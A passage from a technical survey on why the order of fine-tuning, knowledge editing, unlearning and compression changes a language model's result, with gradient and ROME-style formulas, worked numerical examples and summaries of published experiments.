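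Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP models, which match images to text, using eight image classification tasks. The smallest model averaged 48.4% accuracy on these tasks before any change and 71.4% with all eight vectors added. Subtracting one vector cut accuracy on its task from 48.4% to 24.0% on average, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell only from 63.4% to 60.7%.

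The order of addition can't affect any of these results, but the tasks still interfere with each other. With all eight vectors added, the smallest model kept on average 76.5% of the accuracy that the separately fine-tuned copies reached, and the largest kept 88.8%. The shortfall comes entirely from combining the changes.

Preventing this takes a separate condition, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. On inputs from task A, a model with both vectors should behave like a model with τ_A alone, and likewise for B. For two classification tasks, they measure the error as

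ξ = P_A[f(x; θ + τ_A) ≠ f(x; θ + τ_A + τ_B)] + P_B[f(x; θ + τ_B) ≠ f(x; θ + τ_A + τ_B)]

Here f(x; θ) is the class that a model with weights θ predicts for input x, and P_A and P_B are shares of the inputs from tasks A and B. In the experiments, ξ was low when the vectors were scaled down and rose when they were scaled beyond their full length.

Even a perfectly linear model doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of CLIP whose outputs change in exact proportion to changes in the weights, so the effects of the task vectors add up. With the task vectors combined, the smallest of these models kept 85.4% of its single-task accuracy, compared with 76.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. But τ_B can still make unwanted changes to the model's output on A's inputs.

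### Changes that depend on the current weights

Now let each change depend on the weights it starts from, and write δ_A(θ) for the change that A makes to θ. If θ_AB is the result of A followed by B, then

θ_AB = θ + δ_A(θ) + δ_B(θ + δ_A(θ))

Subtracting the same expression with A and B exchanged gives

θ_AB − θ_BA = [δ_B(θ + δ_A(θ)) − δ_B(θ)] − [δ_A(θ + δ_B(θ)) − δ_A(θ)]

The left bracket is the difference that applying A first makes to B's change, and the right bracket is the difference that applying B first makes to A's change. The interventions commute in the weights if the two brackets are equal, including when both are zero. For two linear fact edits, for example, both brackets depend on how much the facts' keys overlap.

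This equation holds for any pair of interventions, smooth or not. To go further, we need to know how the changes depend on the weights, which we can work out with calculus for gradient steps.

### The difference between two gradient steps

Let L_A and L_B be the losses that interventions A and B minimize, with gradients g_A and g_B and Hessians H_A and H_B at the starting weights θ. A Hessian is the matrix of a loss's second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Each intervention takes one step of size η.

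After A's step, the weights are θ − ηg_A. B then uses its gradient at this new point, which is approximately

g_B(θ − ηg_A) = g_B − ηH_B g_A + O(η²)

The last term stands for errors that shrink at least as fast as η². Subtracting η times this gradient gives

θ_AB = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A + O(η³)

Exchanging A and B gives

θ_BA = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B + O(η³)

The terms proportional to η are the same in both orders and cancel, which leaves

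θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this formula for losses with three continuous derivatives near θ and a small enough η. If the steps have different sizes, η_A η_B replaces η². The vector in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields, a standard tool in geometry that *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (Dherin, 2023) brought into the analysis of neural network training. If the bracket is zero everywhere, the continuous-time versions of the two training processes commute exactly. If it is zero only at θ, the leading term disappears but smaller ones may remain.

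The formula also covers gradient ascent. Ascending a loss is the same as descending its negative, which flips the sign of both the gradient and the Hessian, so the predicted gap reverses direction but keeps its size. To leading order, then, unlearning a text and training on it are equally sensitive to whether they come before or after an edit.

A model with one weight, w, shows the formula at work. Start at w = 0, let A pull the weight towards 1 with the loss ½(w − 1)², and let B pull it towards −1 with ½(w + 1)². With η = 0.1, A moves w to 0.1 and B then moves it to −0.01. In the other order, w goes to −0.1 and then to 0.01. The formula gives the difference exactly:

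0.1² × (1 × (−1) − 1 × 1) = −0.02

In either order, the weight ends slightly closer to the target of the last step. Both Hessians are 1 here, so they commute, but the steps don't, because the losses have different minima. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) shows that the same is true of quadratic losses with any number of weights. When the Hessians don't commute, the gap between the two results also depends on where training starts.

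Sweeney also shows that the difference in a test loss L_T between the two orders is approximately η² times the dot product of the bracket with the gradient of L_T. Even a large bracket has little effect on the test loss if the bracket is nearly perpendicular to that gradient. The two orders can therefore give equal scores on one test and quite different scores on another.

Under some conditions, order sensitivity and interference are almost the same. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small image classifiers on two tasks, A and B, in both orders. The damage that learning B did to A was nearly equal to the difference in A's loss between the two orders, with a ratio of 1.00 to 1.20. Kwapong points out that this is close to true by construction, since the task learned last ends up near its best possible loss. The same reasoning fits LoRA with gradient difference,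 where edits worked perfectly when they came last, but not fine-tuning with gradient ascent, where edits failed in both orders.

### Changing different weights is not enough

Two interventions can fail to commute even if they never change the same weight. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, computes xy, and starts with x = 2. Intervention A sets x to 1, and intervention B leaves x alone and chooses y so that xy = 1. Applying A first gives a final y of 1, while applying B first gives a final y of 1/2.

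| How the changes are combined | x | y | xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both calculated from the original weights, then added | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

B never changes x, but the value it gives y depends on x. If B goes first, it sets y to the right value for x = 2, and A then changes x, which makes that value wrong. The order therefore matters, even though A does not depend on y.

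The last row shows that forcing two changes to commute can make the result worse. Fixed changes give the same result in either order, but here that result is the bad one, because B is no longer adjusted to the weights A has changed. A developer who knows that B depends on the weights A produces would do better to run A first.

Gradient steps behave in the same way. If A moves only x and B moves only y, the gap in y is, to leading order,

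η² × (∂²L_B/∂y∂x) × (∂L_A/∂x)

The mixed derivative measures how B's gradient for y changes when x changes. In a transformer, the loss depends on all the layers' weights jointly, so mixed derivatives between layers will rarely be exactly zero. Interventions on different weights are certain to commute only if neither is calculated using weights that the other changes.

Such a dependence can still be too weak to notice. RMU changes an earlier layer than MEMIT does, and so alters the inputs MEMIT uses to calculate its keys, but the order in which they were applied made almost no difference to edit success.

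### Rounding and fixed changes

Two edits that each add a fixed amount to a weight commute, but such an edit may not commute with rounding. Suppose the quantization step is 1, so weights are rounded to whole numbers. A weight starts at 0.4, and an edit always adds 0.3.

- If the edit comes first, the weight becomes 0.7 and rounds to 1.
- If rounding comes first, the weight becomes 0. The edit raises it to 0.3, and the second rounding returns it to 0.

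The edit adds the same number in both cases, but rounding adds 0.3 to a weight of 0.7 and subtracts 0.4 from a weight of 0.4. The second case has the same form as the compression-first models in Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests. Without the final rounding, the two orders would still give different weights, 0.3 if rounding comes first and 1 if the edit comes first.

An edit commutes with rounding if it adds a whole number of steps. In the example, adding 1 to the weight gives 1 whether the edit comes before or after rounding.

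The Lie bracket can't predict how compression interacts with other weight changes, because it is valid only if a small change in the weights causes a small change in what the next operation does. Rounding leaves a weight alone if it is already at an allowed value, but the rounded value jumps by a full step when the weight crosses the midpoint between two allowed values. Pruning is also discontinuous, since a tiny change can decide which of two weights falls below the cutoff. The general equation for δ_A and δ_B still applies to compression, including pruning followed by quantization, but the gradient formula doesn't.

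### How earlier training affects unlearning

The gap between two orders may be small at first and then grow. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient ascent can widen the gap between two models that trained on the same datasets in opposite orders and then went through identical unlearning. The theorem covers linear regression with more weights than the data can determine, where many sets of weights fit the data and the order of training influences which one the model reaches.

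Let X be the matrix of k forget-set inputs and y their target outputs. One step of gradient ascent on the squared error is

θ ← θ + (2η/k)Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

If we subtract this update for one model from the same update for the other, y cancels. The difference between their weights, Δ, therefore follows

Δ after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ Δ at the start, where M = (2η/k)XᵀX

and I is the identity matrix. M has no negative eigenvalues, so each step stretches the difference along the directions that the forget-set inputs span and leaves the rest of it unchanged. If a step stretches one direction by 10%, the difference in that direction is about 117 times larger after 50 steps. Ordinary training on the same data would replace I + M with I − M and, with small steps, shrink the difference instead.

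Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of unlearning can't reliably achieve retrain equivalence, a common goal in which the unlearned model behaves like one trained without the forget set. Both unlearned models are compared with the same retrained model, so once they are far enough apart, at least one must be far from it.

The exponential rate holds for linear regression but is not guaranteed in a language model, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on general instructions, facts about TOFU's invented authors, math problems, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusal stage came first, second, third or last, and kept the other three stages in the same order. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO (which measures the forget loss relative to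 the model before unlearning) and SimNPO (which drops that comparison).

How much the refusals were unlearned depended heavily on when the model had learned them. One epoch of gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect, and report that freshly learned refusals were the slowest to unlearn in all but one combination of model and method. Their table seems to contain two exceptions, both with SimNPO on Qwen models, which still leaves 13 of 15 combinations. Side effects also varied with the order, and on the two largest models the change in accuracy on grade-school math problems differed by more than 20 percentage points.

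One possible reason for the recency effect is that a model that has just learned the refusals is close to a minimum of their loss. The gradient there is small, so the first steps of gradient ascent barely move the weights. Differences in how likely the refusals were before unlearning could also contribute, but they can't fully explain the effect, because some pairs of models with nearly identical starting predictions still diverged during unlearning.

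Training order also affected how thoroughly a model unlearned unsafe answers. Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the unsafe answers. In four orders, only that wording became unlikely, while in the other two, both unsafe answers became less likely than the refusal. The experiment used one small model and few prompts, so the four-to-two split may not hold for other models.

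These results apply to methods that use only the forget set, so they cover gradient ascent but not gradient difference or RMU. The stretching effect might help explain why gradient ascent gave such different results on two 8-bit versions of Llama-3 8B with identical test scores. No one appears to have checked whether this effect amplified the tiny differences between those versions.

### Where the gradient formula stops being reliable

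The formula is accurate for a single small step. In small image classifiers, Kwapong found that the predicted and measured gaps agreed to within 1% for step sizes up to 0.01. At a step size of 0.1, the measured gap in one network was 12% smaller than predicted.

The formula becomes less accurate as training gets longer. A run of k small steps acts roughly like one step of size T = kη, so the formula gives a gap proportional to T². In the example with one weight and targets of 1 and −1, the formula gives 2T², but the true gap for very small steps is 2(1 − e⁻ᵀ)². The formula's value is 10% too high at T = 0.1 and 2.5 times the true gap at T = 1. As T grows further, the formula's value keeps rising, while the true gap levels off at 2 because the weight ends at the target of whichever intervention came last.

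Sweeney tested how quickly this matters in Llama 3.2 1B by using the formula to predict which order of training on two kinds of text would give the lower loss on a third. Sweeney calculated the prediction once, before training, and compared it with the results of longer and longer runs. A random guess would be right half the time.

| Gradient steps on each source | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
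| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 65.3% |

For instruction tuning of a Qwen model, the prediction's accuracy fell from 98.1% at one step to 73.1% at 20. These conditions were easy in some ways, because the formula only had to predict which order was better, not by how much, and the main language model tests trained just two matrices in the final layer. Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran fine-tuning, LoRA and RMU for 25 steps or more. The distance the weights move matters more than the number of steps, but the formula probably can't predict the size of the gaps they measured.

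The trace of an early order effect also fades. *Commutator Memory* used the bracket to identify which order had produced each of two models. It was right in 92% of cases after one step on each source, but further training weakened the signal.

The bracket is still informative over hundreds of steps under some conditions. Kwapong measured its size early in training on the second task and compared it with the final order gap in the first task's loss. The rank correlation was between 0.68 and 0.83 for networks that had learned the first task well, but only 0.03 and 0.29 for a network that had reached 78% accuracy. In the weaker network, the first task's loss still had a large gradient, so training on the second task could raise that loss by moving the weights along the gradient, an effect the bracket doesn't measure well. Even for the well-trained networks, the correlation between the bracket's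 size and the distance between the final weights ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, which is poor for a formula that describes the weights directly.

Rukhovich and colleagues tested the formula on a much longer run. They trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian, favoring one language for 4,000 steps and the other for the next 4,000. The formula predicted the direction of the effect at three of four starting points, but did not reliably predict its size. They suggest that the errors came from the length of the run, noise in the gradients, and their use of Adam, an optimizer that differs from plain gradient descent.

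Adam and AdamW, which developers often use to train language models, keep running averages of past gradients. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that this memory can make the order gap proportional to the step size η, instead of η² as with plain gradient descent. An early gradient stays in the average for many later steps, while a late one affects only the few steps that remain. In a window of 16 steps with typical settings, the first gradient has a total weight of 0.815 and the last has 0.100. Because these weights differ, the terms proportional to η no longer cancel.

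This applies when the optimizer's memory carries over from one dataset to the next. Two separate interventions would normally each start with a fresh optimizer, so the terms proportional to η should cancel again, at least where Adam's steps change smoothly with the weights. But the order of the examples within each intervention still adds noise. Sweeney compared two mixtures of math and code for LoRA training of Llama 3.2 1B, with 25 random shuffles of each. Depending on the learning rate, the shuffle changed which mixture looked better in 17% to 44% of comparisons. The differences in loss were tiny, so this noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.3 in edit success, but it could easily account for some of the smallest gaps between two orders.

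## Overlapping parameters

The simplest explanation for an order effect is that both interventions change the same weights and the later one overwrites the earlier. Unlearning would then damage an earlier edit by changing the weights that hold the new answer, while an edit made after unlearning would survive because no later step changes those weights.

Under the overlapping-parameters hypothesis, order matters because the later intervention replaces the weight values left by the earlier one. Sharing weights isn't enough by itself, since two fixed additions to the same weight commute. The hypothesis predicts that the effect of the last intervention will dominate, that order effects will grow with the overlap, and that interventions on separate weights will show little or no order effect.

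### Four levels of overlap

Whether two methods change "the same weights" depends on the level of comparison. The coarsest level is the layer, but a layer contains several matrices, so two methods can change the same layer without changing any of the same weights. For example, LoRA can change a layer's query and value matrices while MEMIT changes only its MLP output matrix.

Comparing matrices is more precise, and comparing individual weights is more precise still, but two interventions can change all the same weights and still act on different inputs. Suppose a matrix takes inputs with two numbers, x₁ and x₂. One edit changes the output in proportion to x₁ + x₂, and another changes it in proportion to x₁ − x₂. Both edits change every weight in the matrix, but the first has no effect on the input (1, −1) and the second has no effect on (1, 1). If the first edit was meant for (1, 1) and the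 second for (1, −1), neither disturbs the other, because they act on orthogonal input directions.

For MEMIT, overlap measured by weight is very different from overlap measured by direction. In Llama-3 8B, an MLP output matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million weights. A batch of 50 edits will generally change nearly all of them, at least slightly, so MEMIT shares weights with almost anything else that changes the matrix. But MEMIT's formula gives a change of rank 50 at most, which means that its effect on an input depends only on that input's components along at most 50 directions in the 14,336-dimensional input space.

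### Shared layers without an order effect

Kolbeinsson and colleagues directly tested the effect of layer overlap for one pair of methods, RMU and MEMIT. In their main experiments, RMU changes layer 3 and MEMIT changes layers 4 to 8. They also ran a version in which both methods change the same layers, but they don't state which ones.

| Order sensitivity | Separate layers | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|
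| Edit success | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Edit generalization | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| WMDP | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper's text mentions a slight increase in order sensitivity when the layers overlap, but none of these four figures goes up. Only the order-free error on MMLU gets worse, rising from 0.44 to 0.46.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that RMU and MEMIT combine well because both are precise. RMU redirects the model's activations only on text about the unlearning target, and MEMIT changes only what is needed for particular facts. This may be right, but the experiment varied the layers and not the precision of the methods, so it is stronger evidence against an explanation based on layers than for one based on precision.

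Another limitation is that RMU and MEMIT had almost no order effect to begin with, so the experiment could show whether sharing layers creates one but not whether separating layers would remove one.

### Order effects without shared layers

The results for gradient difference and MEMIT help with that second question. Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't make this comparison, so it is an inference from their settings and tables. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers. Gradient difference trains only the last 16 and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8, so they share no layers. Yet their order sensitivity on edit success is 0.40, and the edit succeeds much more when it comes second.

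When gradient difference runs after MEMIT, it doesn't change any of the weights that MEMIT edited, but the edit's success still falls from 0.89 to 0.53. Overwriting can't cause this drop, because the whole edit is still in the model. The later layers must have stopped turning the edited layers' output into the right answer, much as changing x in the earlier two-weight example spoiled a value of y chosen for the old x.

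Some of this loss is the general damage described earlier, so the pair is a poor measure of the damage specific to an edit. The result is still a problem for the hypothesis, because the general damage also depends on the order and occurs without any shared layers.

Shared layers are therefore not sufficient to make the order matter, and separate layers offer no protection. The other pairs of editing and unlearning methods point the same way for edit success:

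| Pair | Shared layers? | Order gap, edit success | Order gap, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, gradient difference | No | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT, gradient difference | No | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| LoRA, gradient difference | Yes | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning, RMU | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT, RMU | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, RMU | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The entries for LoRA assume that it changed every layer, since its settings name the query and value matrices without limiting the layers. The unlearning method is enough to predict whether the gap in edit success is large, while knowing whether the layers overlap hardly helps. The pair with the largest gap shares no layers.

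Overlap is also a poor explanation for how compression interacts with editing. Pruning and quantization act on all the linear layers, so they overlap with every editing method, whichever is applied first. GPTQ and AWQ round the same matrices, but at 3 bits, edits work better when made before GPTQ and after AWQ. The amount of overlap can't explain why the better order differs between the two.

The large gaps for pruning are hard to explain by overwriting for a different reason. Because of recompression, the model is pruned after the edit in both orders, so if the last intervention overwrote the earlier one, the edit should suffer about equally either way. But fine-tuning and LoRA edits survive much better at high sparsity if the model was also pruned before the edit. Pruning can destroy part of an edit by removing weights that hold it, but that alone doesn't explain why the second round of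 pruning does less damage to an edit made after the first.

### Fine-tuning the layers that an edit didn't touch

A larger study of editing followed by fine-tuning gives the hypothesis mixed support. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited models with MEMIT and two other methods, then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks, in 254 configurations. Fine-tuning only the edited layers effectively removed edits, as expected if fine-tuning overwrites them. But fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers.

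Overwriting doesn't easily explain that second result, because the edited weights stayed the same. Perhaps the edited layers partly adjust to changes in the other layers when all layers can change, but can't when they are frozen. However, Cheng and colleagues tested only one order.

The number of parameters that fine-tuning trained was also a poor guide to how many edits it destroyed. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, edit success was 96.6%. It fell to 89.4% after full fine-tuning and to 66.5% after LoRA, which trains far fewer parameters. The result was reversed on Llama 2 7B, where success after 100 MEMIT edits fell from 86.0% to 76.3% with LoRA and to 22.7% with full fine-tuning.

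AlphaEdit, another editor, is designed to avoid overlap by limiting its changes to directions in a matrix that existing knowledge hardly uses, known as the null space. This protects old facts, but the edit still seems vulnerable to later training. On Llama 2 7B with 100 edits, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success by 35 percentage points, from 93.3% to 58.0%, compared with 10 points for MEMIT.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free, because they don't affect the fine-tuning loss. This explanation is incomplete, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along directions that the training inputs use, so it would leave unused directions unchanged. Either the fine-tuning text uses some of the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free, or the training method spreads its changes more widely. LoRA can spread them because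 its matrix A starts with random values, which can point in directions that the inputs don't use.

### The case for overlap at a finer level

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that none of this tests overlap properly, because the only direct test covered one pair of methods and compared layers. Two methods that change the same layers may change different matrices, or different directions in one matrix. Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't measure either, so RMU and MEMIT may have overlapped little even when they changed the same layers.

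The WMDP column in the table above also supports the overlap explanation. LoRA editing after gradient difference brings back much of the unlearned knowledge, while fine-tuning and MEMIT leave it suppressed. LoRA is the only one of the three editors that changes the layers gradient difference trained. LoRA doesn't bring back the knowledge RMU removed, but RMU changes only one layer, and the two methods may not change any of the same matrices in it.

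LoRA differs from the other two editors in how much it disturbs the model, as well as in which layers it changes. Its learning rate was 0.005, compared with 0.00001 for fine-tuning, and it ran for more steps. Used alone, LoRA raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.5 to 19, while the other two editors barely changed perplexity. A method that disturbs the model this much might undo unlearning whichever layers it changes. Limiting LoRA to layers 4 to 8 would separate this explanation from the one based on location, but Kolbeinsson and colleagues report no such run.

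There is better evidence that the choice of individual weights can matter. *One Mask to Rule Them All* reversed most MEMIT edits by removing under 5% of the weights in one layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) compares two ways of removing an unwanted ability by setting parts of the network to zero. One removes whole neurons that are active on the forget set and quiet on the retain set. The other scores each weight by multiplying its input activation by the activation of the neuron it feeds into, and it worked much better. Two interventions might therefore share many neurons but few of the weights that matter to either.

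A useful measure of overlap has to account for how much each weight change matters to the behavior in question, which requires some way of finding where the model stores a fact. Counting shared weights is not enough because gradient methods and MEMIT change most of the weights they have access to, so the count would be high for nearly any two of them applied to the same matrix.

### Whether it matters where a fact is stored

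Researchers usually locate a fact with causal tracing. They run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal activations. They then run it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which makes the correct answer much less likely. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy saved activations into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and measure how much the probability recovers. They infer that the layers that restore the most probability store the fact.

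If each fact were stored in a fixed place, editing should work best at the layers that tracing identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers with ROME, a predecessor of MEMIT that changes one matrix, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer.

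| Used to predict edit success | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Edit success depended heavily on the choice of layer but hardly at all on where tracing located the particular fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

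These figures exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably comes from the failure at the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and added tasks such as erasing a fact, which is close to unlearning. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

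A transformer builds up its answer gradually across layers, and Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contribute. If so, a later intervention can reverse an earlier one without changing any of the same weights, and overlap between the weights would be a poor guide to whether the interventions interfere. Their evidence comes from short factual prompts in English and from models no larger than GPT-J, so it may not extend to other kinds of knowledge or to larger models.

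However, success on the original question is a limited test of an edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that location matters more when the test is whether an edit is robust. They fine-tuned only selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3 8B to change facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared parts chosen by causal tracing with the MLP layers that look up the fact, using the same number of trainable weights for both. To find these layers for the sports facts, they trained simple classifiers to predict the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the layers where accuracy rose sharply.

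After editing, the models were retrained on the true answers for half the athletes and tested on the other half. Models edited in the layers chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers, while those edited in the lookup layers recovered about 20%. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. However, most edit locations worked about equally well when the task was to change the sport of every athlete in one sport.

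Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing tends to select the parts of the model that turn a fact into an answer, and that changing those parts leaves the fact in place. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, since edits at many locations can change an answer, but the change lasts at fewer of them. For the overlap hypothesis, this implies that two interventions aimed at the same fact may change quite different parts of the model, one that looks up the fact and another that expresses it.

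Newer studies disagree about how far the best location depends on the fact:

- *HiEdit* (2026) trains a system to choose layers separately for each fact. On Llama-3 8B, this worked better than choosing layers at random, especially for preserving earlier edits. In a sample of 32 facts, it favored layers 20 and 24 for music and layers 14 and 15 for diseases.
- *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best layer, and that existing methods for choosing layers fail to find it.
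- *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds that layers with stronger tracing effects do give better edits, in models that take speech as well as text.
- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds only a small advantage on the basic test. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% in the last three layers, although the gap on a harder test of generalization was four points.
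- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) relies on trial and error, testing every block of four adjacent layers on 500 facts, because settings that suit one model often don't suit another.

Editing a fact can work best in a layer that doesn't store it, so even a reliable rule for choosing which layers to edit wouldn't show which interventions overlap. The studies also use different editors and different kinds of models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

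### Models built with known locations

Another approach is to decide where a model will store information before it learns it. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) did this with invented personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities, in OLMo models with one and seven billion weights. It divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and gave each group a random, non-overlapping 5% of the weights, leaving out a few parts of the model such as the last two layers. Training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain set, so the two sets were stored in separate weights by construction.

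The models memorized many of the details and performed about as well as before on general tests. Random, scattered weights can hold such facts, which fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that many parts of a model could store a fact and some happen to do so. The details were also hard to locate from the finished weights. A classifier trained to detect the effects of the masks scored 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing.

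Boglioni and colleagues then ran current unlearning methods on these models. The methods did well judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise in which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the forgotten details. A simple gradient method given the right weights to change erased the details more thoroughly and resisted the attacks better.

This is the most direct evidence that targeting individual weights can matter, and it suggests that the layer test was too coarse. But the training was designed to produce this separation. In ordinary models, localization methods select largely the same neurons for different memorized passages, according to work by Chang and colleagues that Boglioni and colleagues cite. Boglioni and colleagues also studied unlearning alone, without a second intervention. No one appears to have varied the overlap between two interventions at the level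 of individual weights and measured the results in both orders.

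## Shared representations

According to the shared-representations hypothesis, interventions interfere because different facts or skills use overlapping directions in the model's activations, regardless of which weights the interventions change. When gradient difference was applied after MEMIT on Llama-3 8B, it damaged the edits without changing any of the weights that held them. Overlapping parameters can't explain that result, but the two methods could still have interfered through the activations that pass from the edited layers to later ones.

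A direction is a pattern across all the numbers in an activation vector. The hypothesis predicts that the order of two interventions matters more when the activations they act on overlap more, even if the interventions are in different layers. It also predicts that two interventions on the same matrix can commute if they act on orthogonal activations.

Unrelated facts may overlap because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Elhage and colleagues described this in small artificial networks. Three dimensions have room for only three orthogonal directions. A network that fits six features into them must use roughly orthogonal directions, so each feature adds some noise to the others. The MLP keys in Llama-3 8B have 14,336 dimensions, and the model surely knows more facts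 than that.

### Why two edits to one matrix may not commute

The effect of overlap can be worked out exactly for ROME, the one-matrix predecessor of MEMIT. To make a matrix W return the value v for the key k, ROME adds ruᵀ to it:

W → W + ruᵀ, with r = v − Wk and u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here r is W's error on this key, and C is the covariance of the keys that ordinary text produces. Because uᵀk = 1, the new matrix returns exactly v for k. For any other key k′, the edit changes the output by r(uᵀk′), so uᵀk′ measures how much the edit affects that key.

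Now take two edits, and let r₁ and r₂ be the errors on their keys at the original W. Edit 1 changes the output for k₂ by r₁(u₁ᵀk₂), which leaves edit 2 with an error of r₂ − r₁(u₁ᵀk₂) to correct. After both edits, the matrix is

W₁₂ = W + r₁u₁ᵀ + r₂u₂ᵀ − (u₁ᵀk₂) r₁u₂ᵀ

Subtracting the result of the reverse order gives

W₁₂ − W₂₁ = (u₂ᵀk₁) r₂u₁ᵀ − (u₁ᵀk₂) r₁u₂ᵀ

Both terms contain the factor k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂, so the edits commute if it is zero. If both errors are nonzero and the keys point along different lines, the edits commute only in that case. (If one key is a multiple of the other, they also commute when the targets are in the same proportion, because the first edit then does the work of both.)

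For example, let C be the identity matrix and start from W = (0, 0). The keys are k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and both should return 1. Edit 1 changes W to (1, 0), which already returns 0.6 for k₂. Edit 2 corrects the remaining 0.4 by adding 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) to W, which also raises the output for k₁ above its target.

| Order | Final W | Output for k₁ | Output for k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1, then edit 2 | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1.00 |
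| Edit 2, then edit 1 | (1.00, 0.80) | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Both solved together | (1.00, 0.50) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, one matrix returns the right value for both facts, so the two facts are compatible. Whichever edit is made first ends at 1.24 because the second is computed without regard to it.

The damage also depends on the edits' target values. If the target for k₂ is −1 instead of 1, the overlap between the keys stays the same, but the later edit almost completely undoes the earlier one. The earlier edit's output ends at 0.04 if edit 1 came first and at −0.04 if edit 2 did, close to its starting value of zero.

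Two keys can look very similar and still not interfere, because C⁻¹ gives less weight to the directions that all keys share. For example, k₁ = (3, 1) and k₂ = (3, −1) have an ordinary dot product of 8. But if C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, then k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ = 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, so the edits commute. Rescaling keys in this way is called whitening.

Plain gradient descent uses the keys without whitening them. For the squared error on one fact, a gradient step adds ηrkᵀ to W, and the gradient-step formula gives a difference of η²(k₁ᵀk₂)(r₂k₁ᵀ − r₁k₂ᵀ) between the two orders. Facts whose keys are orthogonal under ROME's whitening may therefore still interfere under fine-tuning or gradient-based unlearning.

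### When a later edit takes account of earlier ones

Edits with overlapping keys can still commute. In the example, suppose the later edit must leave the output for the earlier key unchanged. After edit 1, only the second weight can then change, and raising it to 0.5 gives (1.00, 0.50). Starting with edit 2 gives the same matrix.

The order of edits also doesn't matter under a softer constraint, where each edit penalizes changes to the outputs for all earlier edited keys, provided the keys and targets stay fixed. The edits then carry out recursive least squares, a standard method that gives the same answer as fitting all the facts together.

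In this linear model, an order effect therefore requires both overlapping keys and a later change that does not account for the earlier one. Interventions of different kinds normally do not account for each other, because unlearning methods are not given the keys that an editor used, and editors are not given the directions that unlearning changed.

### Collisions between layers

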